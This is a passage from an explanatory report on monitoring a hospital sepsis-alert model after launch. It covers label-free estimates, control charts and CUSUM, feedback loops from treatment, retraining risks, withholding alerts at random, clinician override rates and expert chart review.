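Average thresholded confidence estimates positive predictive value without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. The hospital starts with past alerts whose outcomes it knows. If 80 of 200 were correct, it chooses a threshold that exactly 80 of the 200 probabilities exceed, such as 0.45. The 80 alerts above the threshold need not be the 80 that were correct. In a new month, the hospital uses the share of alerts above 0.45 as its estimate of positive predictive value. If 105 of 300 alerts are above the threshold, the estimate is 35%.

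The original method estimated only accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues set separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged images, which let them estimate sensitivity and positive predictive value as well. This version did best overall on images from other collections.

They also tested it on artificial changes. In one, they added white bars to the images so that the model would learn to treat the bars as a sign of disease, and then changed how often the bars matched the diagnosis. The estimates fell as the model became less accurate, but they were still too high.

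Another test varied the share of images that showed fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. The threshold-based estimates were close to the truth at 38%, the share in the original collection, but became less accurate as the share moved away from that figure. Confidence-based estimates were accurate only at shares where the model was well calibrated. This is a serious weakness for a sepsis monitor, because the number of septic patients changes from month to month and is one of the things the hospital wants to find out.

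#### Disagreement between models

Other methods compare the recommender with a second model for the same task. Whenever one model raises an alert for a patient and the other does not, one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 20% of this month's patients, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one model is wrong for 10% of patients or more. In the original worked example, the recommender was wrong for 7% (140 of 2,000). If the second model used to be about as good, at least one of them has become worse.

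This reasoning requires no assumption about calibration, but it gives only a minimum. Two models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes, and when both are wrong about a patient they agree. To estimate the error rate from disagreement, the hospital has to assume that disagreement and the error rate are related as they were for past patients. It also has to build and maintain the second model. Flühmann and colleagues excluded such methods from their comparison and focused on ones that need only a single model's scores.

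#### How precise are the estimates?

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method that estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of correct answers in its training data. Most of the estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate, which might be accurate enough to notice a detector that has stopped working. However, the invented recommender catches 76% of septic patients in time and its required minimum is 75%, so an estimate that could be wrong by five or ten points would not show whether it still meets that minimum.

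### Identical data, different answers

No method can detect every loss of accuracy before outcomes are known. Suppose the hospital's measurements for its 2,000 patients and the recommender's scores are exactly the same in two different months. In the first month, 80 of the 200 alerts are correct. In the second, only 40 are correct because many patients have a new virus that looks like sepsis in the data.

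A method that doesn't use outcomes can use only the measurements and the scores. These are identical in both months, so the method gives the same estimate for each, although the true values are 80 and 40. An estimate of 80 is wrong by 40 in the second month. An estimate of 60 is wrong by 20 in both months, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 20 in at least one of them.

The same argument in symbols, where x stands for one possible set of measurements, is:

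accuracy = sum over all x of P(x) × P(the recommendation is right, given x)

Data without outcomes show how common each kind of patient is, but not how likely each outcome is for a given kind of patient, which is what changes in concept drift. More patients or a better algorithm can't help, because neither supplies the missing outcomes.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged relation between inputs and answers as a common assumption of performance estimation. Soin and colleagues state that they made this assumption in their experiments, and Kivimäki warns that PAPE is not guaranteed to work without it. The assumption is often reasonable for a few months in a stable hospital, but the hospital can't confirm it from the data used to estimate performance.

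In practice, concept drift usually changes the data at least slightly. A real virus would probably bring in more patients with fever, which might trigger an alarm on a temperature monitor. But the alarm would reflect the change in patients, and its size wouldn't show how many recommendations were wrong.

### Uses of monitoring without outcomes

These methods work well for finding broken data feeds. If oxygen readings stop arriving or temperatures switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the change is large enough for a test to detect within hours, long before any diagnosis. The hospital can repair the feed without first knowing how the fault affects sensitivity.

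Checks that don't require outcomes can also help the hospital decide when to pay for a new test of the model's performance. Kore and colleagues suggest that an alarm about the data can prompt such a test where ground truth is slow or expensive to obtain. Even a few outcomes are useful then. If the estimated positive predictive value is 40% but doctors review 50 randomly chosen alerts and find only 11 correct, the estimate is probably wrong, because a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time if the estimate were right.

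They also describe using input monitoring to keep such reviews representative. Suppose the hospital reviews the records of 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients used to be 90% men, and the recommender is right for 92% of the men and 80% of the women. The review gives an accuracy of about 91%. If the mix reverses and the hospital keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women, the review will still give 91%, although the true accuracy is now about 81%. Monitoring the inputs would show that the sample no longer matches the patients.

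In a safety case, stable inputs can support the claim that current patients resemble those in the original assessment, but they aren't enough to show that the recommender catches at least 75% of septic patients in time. Some reviews have to follow a fixed schedule, because a hospital that reviews records only after an alarm will miss the months when the data seem normal but the right answers have changed.

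## Measuring accuracy when recommendations change the outcomes

Once the diagnoses arrive, the hospital can count how many septic patients the recommender flagged, but it must still distinguish a real fall in sensitivity from random monthly variation. Measuring sensitivity is harder after launch, because alerts lead to treatment, which can prevent the outcome the hospital meant to count. The statistics are simplest when alerts don't affect outcomes, as in a silent run.

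### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. In the original worked example, the recommender flagged 80 of the month's 100 septic patients. If its true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error, a measure of how much the monthly figure varies by chance, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points

Engineers usually set the limits three standard errors from the expected value, which gives a lower limit of 68%. This limit shows only whether chance could explain a drop in sensitivity. The hospital works out the lowest safe sensitivity separately, from the hazard.

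If a recommender's true sensitivity is 80%, its measured monthly sensitivity would fall below 68% by chance about once in 50 years. But if its true sensitivity drops to 70%, the chance of an alarm each month is only about 30%. An alarm would take three and a half months on average, and the recommender would meanwhile miss about 35 septic patients it would have caught before. Setting the limit at two standard errors below 80%, or 72%, would raise the monthly chance of detection to 62% but cause a false alarm about every four years.

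The chart is slow because it judges each month separately. Sensitivities of 71%, 69%, 72% and 70% in successive months would raise no alarm because each is above the 68% limit. But if the recommender's true sensitivity were 80%, the probability of it catching so few of the 400 patients over those four months would be less than 1 in 100,000.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one patient to the next. The hospital chooses two miss rates to compare, such as the expected 20% and a worrying 30%. After each septic patient, it updates a running score:

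S = max(0, S + w)

The weight w is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at the worse miss rate, 0.3, than at 0.2. A miss adds ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.405 to the score, and a hit adds ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = −0.134. Starting from 0, the sequence miss, miss, hit, hit, hit, miss gives scores of 0.41, 0.81, 0.68, 0.54, 0.41 and 0.82. The score can't go below 0, so a long run of good results can't lower it so far that a later fault is hidden.

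If the recommender misses 20% of septic patients, the score keeps drifting back towards 0. At 30% it rises by about 2.8 for every 100 patients. The hospital sets a level, h, at which the score raises an alarm. A higher level means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. With 100 septic patients a month, the approximate averages are:

| Method | Time between false alarms | Delay after sensitivity falls to 70% |
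|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 8 months | 0.8 months |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 6 years | 1.5 months |
| CUSUM, h = 7 | 45 years | 2.2 months |
| Monthly chart, limit 68% | 50 years | 3.5 months |

The cumulative sum detects the fault more than a month sooner than the monthly chart, with about the same rate of false alarms. The hospital might prefer an even lower level. A false alarm every eight months is acceptable if an investigation takes two days and each month of delay means ten more missed patients.

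Smaller faults take longer to find. If sensitivity falls only to 76%, the cumulative sum with h = 5 takes about seven months on average to detect the drop. Late diagnoses add to every figure in the last column, because the hospital can't update the score for a patient until it knows whether they had sepsis.

### Repeated testing and small groups

Repeated tests on outcomes cause false alarms just as repeated tests on inputs do. If a fresh test each month has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

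One solution is to set the chance of a false alarm for the whole monitoring period. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) does this with a cumulative sum. A hospital might allow a total chance of 10% and decide how much of it to use by each date. The method then simulates many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and adjusts the alarm level so that only the planned share of them would cause an alarm by each date. It first needs data on some patients from a period of normal performance. In the paper's simulations, it gave more false alarms than planned when there were too few of these patients.

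Small groups are harder to monitor. The hospital sees only ten septic patients on chemotherapy a month, so it would take 15 months to see the 150 patients that the cumulative sum with h = 5 needs. The hospital could tune a separate chart to detect a drop from 80% to 50%, which would take about 20 patients, or two months, but smaller losses in this group might go unnoticed for a long time.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three standards a hospital could use for monitoring a model. The hospital could require a minimum positive predictive value on average, a minimum in each of several named subgroups, or predicted probabilities that are not too extreme for any kind of patient. The last standard is the most sensitive to change, but an alarm under it may concern a very small group and may mean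 only that the model was never well calibrated for those patients.

### FAMOS and monitoring across sites

A hospital with too few patients could combine its results with those of other hospitals. FAMOS, the platform that Luis and colleagues tested on two chest X-ray tools, partly supports this. In the simulation, it processed 898 stored X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at the other. Each trust analysed the images on its own computers and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. Results appeared there an average of 20 seconds after the platform received an image.

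FAMOS uses a cumulative sum that allows for differences between patients. For each finding, a statistical model first estimates from age and sex how likely the tool is to report it. If that probability is p, and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds, the standard weights are:

- finding reported: ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))
- finding not reported: −ln(1 + p)

A reported finding adds 0.60 to the score when p is 10%, but only 0.29 when p is 50%, because the report is less surprising. Luis and colleagues set the alarm levels by simulating 5,000 series with no change. They acknowledge that age and sex may not account for every difference between patients.

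The platform pools only summary figures, and the study reports no chart combining cases from the two trusts. An alarm at one trust might warn the other, but this arrangement would not shorten the hypothetical hospital's 15-month wait for chemotherapy patients.

Pooling counts across hospitals would shorten the time needed to collect enough cases. If ten similar hospitals each reported their hits and misses, the pooled data would cover 100 septic chemotherapy patients a month, and no hospital would need to share patient records. But the total could hide a fault at one hospital. If sensitivity there fell from 80% to 50%, the pooled figure would fall only to 77%, so each hospital would still need its own chart.

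The study's data on readers illustrate both effects. When all four readers at the trust where agreement with the tools rose were analysed together, the odds of accepting a tool's output increased by about 8% with each session, although no reader's individual chart crossed its limit. The combined trend also concealed that one reader agreed with the tools more and more often while another agreed less and less.

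### When treatment prevents the recorded outcome

All these charts assume that a recommendation doesn't change the outcome used to judge it. Under the research definition, a patient has sepsis only if an organ-failure score worsens. Antibiotics can sometimes stop an infection before that happens, and the record then shows a patient who never had sepsis.

In its silent run, the invented hospital records sepsis in 80 of the 200 flagged patients and 20 of the others each month. It then switches on the alerts, and prompt treatment prevents the recorded outcome in half of the 80. The hospital now records 40 cases among the flagged patients and still 20 among the rest. Apparent positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20% (40 of 200), and apparent sensitivity from 80% to 67% (40 of 60), even though the model gives every patient the same score as before.

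If s is the true sensitivity and e is the share of outcomes that treatment prevents among flagged patients, then:

apparent sensitivity = s(1 − e) ÷ (1 − se)

| Outcomes prevented among flagged patients | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| A quarter | 30% | 75% |
| Half | 20% | 67% |
| Three-quarters | 10% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If treatment prevented every outcome a recommender predicted, the recommender would look useless. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explain in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. If half the outcomes were prevented, the cumulative sum with h = 5 would raise an alarm in less than two months. A hospital that interpreted the alarm as a model failure might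 switch off a recommender that was preventing organ failure in 40 patients a month.

The same effect can hide a real fault. Suppose true sensitivity later drops to 70% and staff become slower to respond, so that treatment prevents only 10 of the 70 outcomes among correctly flagged patients. The record would contain 60 cases among flagged patients and 30 among the others. Apparent sensitivity would still be 67%, and apparent positive predictive value would rise from 20% to about 32%, even though both the recommender and the care had become worse.

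Other effects push the figures in the opposite direction. For example, an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues give a similar example, in which emergency doctors are more likely to readmit a patient whom a model rated as likely to return. Staff may also consult a model only for difficult cases, so its measured accuracy describes only those cases. Several of these biases can occur at once, and they can change as staff trust the model more or less.

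A prediction can also come true because doctors withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it and dies, as the model predicted. Even if care has since improved and ECMO would now save 30% of such patients, nobody at this hospital would find out, because none of them would receive it.

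A sepsis alert that works can therefore look inaccurate, while a model that leads doctors to give up on patients too early can look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn about the second problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A safety case based only on accuracy after launch could favour the more dangerous system.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

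Retraining the model on recent records, the usual response to falling accuracy, can harm patients here. The invented hospital's new records show sepsis in 20% of the patients who used to be flagged, so a retrained model estimates their risk at 20%. If the hospital sends an alert only when the probability is at least 30%, these patients no longer get one. They lose the prompt treatment that was protecting them, and the monthly number with organ failure rises from 40 back to 80.

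If retrained again, the model would learn the original risk of 40% and restore the alerts. The hospital could alternate between a model that works and one that doesn't. A real model would not treat all 200 patients alike, so the swings would be less extreme.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't always solve the problem, because retraining can also rank patients in the wrong order. For example, one group might have bacterial pneumonia, with a risk of 40% without an alert and 10% with prompt antibiotics. Another might have a fungal infection, which antibiotics don't treat, so an alert reduces its risk only from 30% to 25%. A model trained on the new records would rank the fungal group as more urgent. Any threshold low enough to include the pneumonia group would also include the fungal group and everyone whose risk fell between the two.

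Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatment worked. The main measure was specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, with sensitivity fixed at 90%. They tried three situations:

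- A hospital retrained a model that predicts death. After one round, the model lost 9% to 39% in specificity.
- A hospital built a model to predict death after it had already begun using one for acute kidney injury. The new model lost 8% to 15% in specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

If the hypothetical hospital's recommender lost nine percentage points of specificity, it would raise 171 more false alerts a month among the 1,900 patients without sepsis.

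In the second situation, a model can perform worse because a different model has altered its training data. As Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains, a model that helps prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that follow it, so a later model for predicting death learns from changed records. Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions affected. Without this information, developers of a new model can't separate the altered records from the others.

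These figures don't predict results at any particular hospital because, as Vaid and colleagues note, hospitals rarely know in advance how well an intervention will work or how often clinicians will follow a model. They simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. The wide ranges reflect these choices. A treatment with little effect on the outcome would do little damage to the data.

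Retraining can work well when a model's predictions don't affect the records used for retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that uses emergency triage information to predict hospital admissions. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.875, while a version retrained every six months had 0.893. Retraining every three months gave no further benefit, with an AUROC of 0.892. Because the model's use was only simulated, its predictions couldn't influence admissions, so the later records were safe to use for retraining.

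Fixed rules for retraining don't account for this difference. Al-Horani and Tadesse list feedback loops among the ways clinical AI can fail, yet they recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months, once a hospital has at least 5,000 new patient encounters. The hypothetical hospital would reach that number in under three months. Al-Horani and Tadesse's procedure includes a human review of clinical impact and root causes before any decision. If a recommender prompts effective treatment, the reviewers would first have to ask whether the new outcomes are suitable for training. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting a model may not be the best response, and suggest including the treatment in the model.

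### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital can find out what would have happened without alerts by withholding them from a random group of patients, known as a hold-out set. The recommender still scores these patients, but they receive ordinary care without the scores. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) proposes retraining models only on such patients. Doctors can give them any treatment they would give other patients. The new model then predicts a patient's risk under typical care without a model, which is how Chislett and colleagues assume users will read the score.

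Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. If the invented hospital withholds a tenth of its alerts, or 20 a month, about 8 of those patients (40%) should develop sepsis, compared with 20% of those whose alerts staff saw. The 40% is the model's positive predictive value, undistorted by the alerts. The difference of 20 percentage points measures how much the alerts help.

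The hospital needs both results. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction (2020)* argues that measures of a model's accuracy don't show how many bad outcomes its use will prevent. For example, an alert may correctly identify a septic patient whom staff are already treating. Randomly withholding alerts can reveal this, because the rate of sepsis would be the same with and without them.

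The hospital can also estimate sensitivity this way. It multiplies the 8 cases by 10 to estimate that 80 of the flagged patients would have developed sepsis without an alert, then adds the 20 cases among patients who were never flagged. After a year, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Using only the outcomes of a tenth of all patients would widen the margin to about seven points, because the hospital would discard most of the missed cases.

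Staff have to know which patients have no score, or they may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. But knowing this might make them watch those patients more closely than they would in ordinary care. Doctors may also apply to them what they learn from other patients' alerts. Both effects would make the hold-out group look healthier than it would in a hospital without the recommender.

The experiment would cause serious harm in this example. Prompt treatment prevents sepsis in half of the correctly flagged patients, so withholding 20 alerts a month would leave about four people with organ failure that an alert would have prevented. Withholding 2% of alerts would reduce this to fewer than one person a month, but would widen the margin of error on sensitivity after a year to about six percentage points.

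### Staggered introduction

A hospital that cannot switch on alerts in every ward at once can introduce them ward by ward, in random order, and compare wards that have them with wards that are still waiting. For example, if five wards each have 20 septic patients a month, and one ward starts immediately and another follows every two months, the waiting wards will treat about 400 such patients whose care the alerts did not influence.

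Comparing different wards in the same month also protects against seasonal changes. If the hospital compared the months before and after launch, an influenza outbreak could look like an effect of the software. But wards differ in their patients and staff, and five is a small number to randomise. A transplant ward and a routine surgery ward won't balance each other. Nurses who move between wards may also take new habits with them.

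The comparison ends when the last ward switches on the alerts, so it can show how much they change outcomes at launch but not whether the recommender is still accurate three years later. Testing that would require some places to go without alerts again. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding them from whole hospitals or regions chosen at random, which lets each doctor treat all patients alike. However, care would then depend on where a patient lives, a "postcode lottery", and the chosen places may not represent the rest.

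### Adjusting for treatment

Statisticians can try to reconstruct the missing outcomes from ordinary records, using flagged patients who don't receive prompt treatment to represent those who do. If staff treat 190 of the 200 flagged patients promptly, each of the other 10 represents 20 patients. Four cases of sepsis among the 10 would imply 80 among the 200, which is the correct answer.

This estimate is fragile, because one case more or fewer changes it by 20. It also assumes that staff chose whom to treat regardless of who was really ill, but they are likely not to treat patients who look well. If this selection means that only one of the 10 develops sepsis, the estimate falls to 20. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating (2022)* also says that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate "natural" hold-out set.

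Feng, Gossmann and colleagues follow only untreated patients and check whether the outcomes at each level of predicted risk have changed, so they don't need to estimate how likely each patient was to be treated. The method works if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It also works if doctors use information the model lacks, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if untreated patients with a score of 40% always have a risk ten points below that of the whole group with that score, a fall from 30% to 20% among the untreated means that the whole group's risk also fell by ten points.

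The method works less well when clinicians rely heavily on the model. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, alarms came much later because few of those patients remained untreated. Heavy reliance made little difference when the deterioration also affected low-risk patients. In a test of the second assumption, the chance of detecting a fault fell by 30% when clinicians changed how they selected patients at the moment the model deteriorated.

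They also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients counted as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart's score began to climb in May 2020, but the alarm came only late that year. The alarm was plausible because the hospital had changed how it gave these drugs and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery. But the analysis relied on the first assumption, and an anaesthetist may well give extra drugs because of something that isn't among the model's inputs.

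They then retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and the rest for monitoring. The model's AUROC had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63, so it was still poor at distinguishing patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. The chart raised no alarm because it tested only calibration. In simulations, retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later than with a fixed model. After a small change, the chart raised no alarm in more than half the runs, often because the updates had already corrected the model.

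A hospital might want to know whether its own recommender caused a change in its data. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)*, a review of predictions that alter outcomes, lists a method, CB-PDD, that aims to distinguish changes caused by a model from changes with external causes. The review also notes that causal monitoring depends on whether the model's effect can be identified from the data. If every flagged patient receives treatment, ordinary records contain no comparable untreated patients, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for their absence.

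### Outcomes that treatment does not alter

Some outcomes are already fixed when the alert appears. If a recommender flags a tumour on an X-ray, a later biopsy can confirm it, and ordering the biopsy doesn't create or remove the tumour. But if it predicts that a patient will develop septic shock tomorrow, good treatment today can make the prediction false.

The invented hospital could therefore judge some alerts by the patient's condition at the time. It could test for bacteria in blood taken before the first dose of antibiotics, so that later treatment could not change the result. But many patients with sepsis have no detectable bacteria in their blood, and bacteria in the blood don't prove that organs are failing. The hospital would be measuring how well the recommender detects bloodstream infection, which is only part of its purpose.

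An alert can affect whether a patient is tested even when it doesn't affect the outcome. Doctors are more likely to order a blood test for a flagged patient, so they will find more infections in that group and miss some among unflagged patients. Statisticians call this verification bias. To avoid it, the hospital would also have to test a random sample of unflagged patients. If it tested 180 of the 1,800 each month, it would expect to include only about two of the 20 whom the recommender missed, so the estimate of sensitivity would be very imprecise. Experts can supply some of the missing information by reviewing patients' records, although they may disagree.

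### Is it ethical to withhold alerts?

Withholding alerts from a hold-out set of patients puts them at risk for the benefit of others. Doctors have a duty to use accurate information that could help their patients, and a hold-out set takes that information away. It also prevents patients from considering the score in their own decisions. Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable when patients could be directly harmed, even if they volunteer.

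Their main reply is that every patient depends on someone having gone without a score. If the hospital retrains its model on outcomes that its scores have changed, the new scores may become less accurate for everyone, and high-risk patients may miss treatment because the new model underestimates their risk. This harm lasts as long as the hospital uses the model. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* admits that hold-out sets look "ethically tenuous" in medicine, and defends them mainly by arguing that many settings have no viable alternative.

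That reply is stronger for retraining than for monitoring. A hospital can postpone retraining and keep using the old model, whose scores are unchanged even though its apparent accuracy has dropped. The hospital can also learn something from a staggered launch or from tests before treatment. These methods have serious gaps, but to justify the withholding, the hospital would have to show that the gaps endanger more patients.

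Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may serve under-represented groups badly. Very sick patients often can't give consent. Chislett and colleagues favour random selection on statistical grounds. They add that it does not systematically expose one sex or ethnic group to more of the risk, but the risk may not be worth taking even if it is shared fairly.

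Withholding alerts is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether they help. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is the usual justification for a randomised trial. Once the invented hospital has good evidence that alerts prevent half the cases of organ failure among correctly flagged patients, withholding a tenth of the alerts indefinitely would be very hard to defend.

The hospital could still withhold alerts at random from patients whose scores are barely above the threshold, if doctors are unsure whether alerts benefit those patients. This would show whether the threshold is in the right place. The hospital would learn nothing about the patients with the highest scores, whom it has the strongest reason to treat and whose outcomes its alerts are most likely to change.

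## Human overrides, expert review and automated graders

When prompt treatment prevents sepsis, the outcome can't show whether the alert was right. Someone who reads the patient's chart may still be able to tell, because later treatment doesn't change the blood pressure and lactate recorded at 9:00. The invented hospital already collects such a judgement each time a doctor or nurse accepts or overrides an alert. It can also ask experts to review a sample of patients later, or have a language model grade every case.

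### What an override rate can show

If staff override 60 of the month's 200 alerts, the override rate is 30%. That rate doesn't measure the share of bad alerts, because people also override good advice and accept bad advice. Overriding is often the normal response to older, rule-based alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates from 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings at different health systems.

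Override rates can vary as widely for a single alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning about common painkillers (NSAIDs, such as ibuprofen) for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. The alert appeared 2,361 times, and doctors overrode it 37% of the time overall, 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of earlier NSAID use and, by subtraction, only 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could keep taking it. Rheumatologists probably see many such patients, which could explain much of the gap between specialties, but the figures don't show whether the doctors were right.

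Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, check the chart or talk to the patient first. In just 11, they said they would order a different dose.

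An alert can also reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a reminder to check the home medication of patients admitted to hospital that also appeared by accident when outpatient clinicians opened the record. Those clinicians had good reason to dismiss it, and retraining a model would not have helped.

Users may also be tired of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so clinicians dismiss true ones too. In a British study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one time, so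 busier wards might explain the difference, and it relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

The hospital can check its own log for signs of fatigue. Tired users would probably dismiss alerts faster and more often towards the end of a shift, regardless of the alerts' quality. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to track response times, reasons for overrides and later safety problems instead of relying on a single override rate.

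A low override rate is also hard to interpret. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A hospital that tracked only how often its inexperienced radiologists accepted the suggestions might conclude that the software was working well.

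### Safe and unsafe doses in a simulated ward

To measure how often doctors stop bad advice, researchers have to know which advice is bad. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote the recommendations themselves for the simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* presents the simulation as part of a project on the AI Clinician, Imperial College's dosing system.

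Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the suggested dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They believed that the AI had done well on past data but had not yet been tested on new patients.

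Each doctor received six suggestions, four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe suggestions were extreme, such as a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

| | Safe suggestions (152) | Unsafe suggestions (76) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

According to the paper's abstract, doctors "rejected" 92% of unsafe suggestions. That figure includes cases where the doctor would have let the dose go ahead but asked for a senior opinion, which the researchers expect would usually have stopped it. On their own, the doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses go ahead, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for help.

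Colleagues can also weaken the check. Each doctor faced two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had intended to stop.

The researchers asked whether doctors agreed with a suggested dose separately from whether it should be stopped, because a doctor can prefer a different dose without thinking the suggested one is dangerous. An override button with only "accept" and "reject" combines these two judgements. It also doesn't record when a suggestion partly influences a doctor's decision. In 46% of cases, doctors changed at least one of their doses after seeing the suggestion.

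These results show why the override rate is a poor alarm. If doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, and u is the share that are unsafe, then:

override rate = 0.83u + 0.29(1 − u) = 0.29 + 0.54u

If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, the override rate is 30.1%. Doubling the unsafe share to 4% raises the override rate only to 31.2%. For 200 recommendations a month, that is about two more overrides, while chance alone can easily move the monthly count by 13 in either direction.

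Overrides are more useful as a place to look for errors. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would override about 300 recommendations, including 17 of the unsafe ones. An expert who read 300 random recommendations would find about six unsafe ones. But the overrides would not include the three unsafe recommendations that doctors accepted, which are the ones that could hurt someone.

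Explanations did not clearly help the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of them looked. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The four explanations beside it received little more attention than in safe cases, although the study was too small to rule out a real difference. The doctors also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often.

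The figure could be well below 83% on a real ward. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and a third of the suggestions they saw were unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have been unusually easy to catch. A simple dose limit might have blocked some of them before the doctors saw them. The mammogram suggestions were probably harder to recognise as wrong, and most radiologists followed them.

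The hospital could run its own simulation each year to see which AI errors its staff catch. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends that staff practise overriding incorrect results in a simulated or offline setting. It suggests this as training, so the hospital would also have to record how staff performed.

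### Reviewing a sample of charts

Users can't override an alert that never appears, so the hospital needs experts to look for missed cases. In the original worked example, the recommender misses 20 of the 1,800 patients it does not flag. A doctor who reads 100 of those 1,800 charts at random will find about one missed case on average, and will find none about a third of the time.

Finding no errors in a larger sample is still weak evidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random charts contain no error is:

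(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, a review of 300 charts has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A clean review is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 18 missed cases a month. Dividing 3 by the number of charts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

Measuring sensitivity takes far more work. With 80 correct alerts, sensitivity is at least 75% only if the system missed no more than 26 cases. If it actually missed 20, the hospital would need to review about 2,200 random charts, spread over several months, to be 95% confident that the number is not above 26. At ten minutes a chart, that is more than 360 hours of a doctor's time.

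Targeted sampling finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose 200 of the unflagged patients showed a warning sign, such as a score just below the threshold or a later move to intensive care, and these 200 include 15 of the 20 missed cases. Reviewers who read 100 of those charts and 100 of the other 1,600 will find about eight missed cases, compared with about two if they read 200 charts chosen at random.

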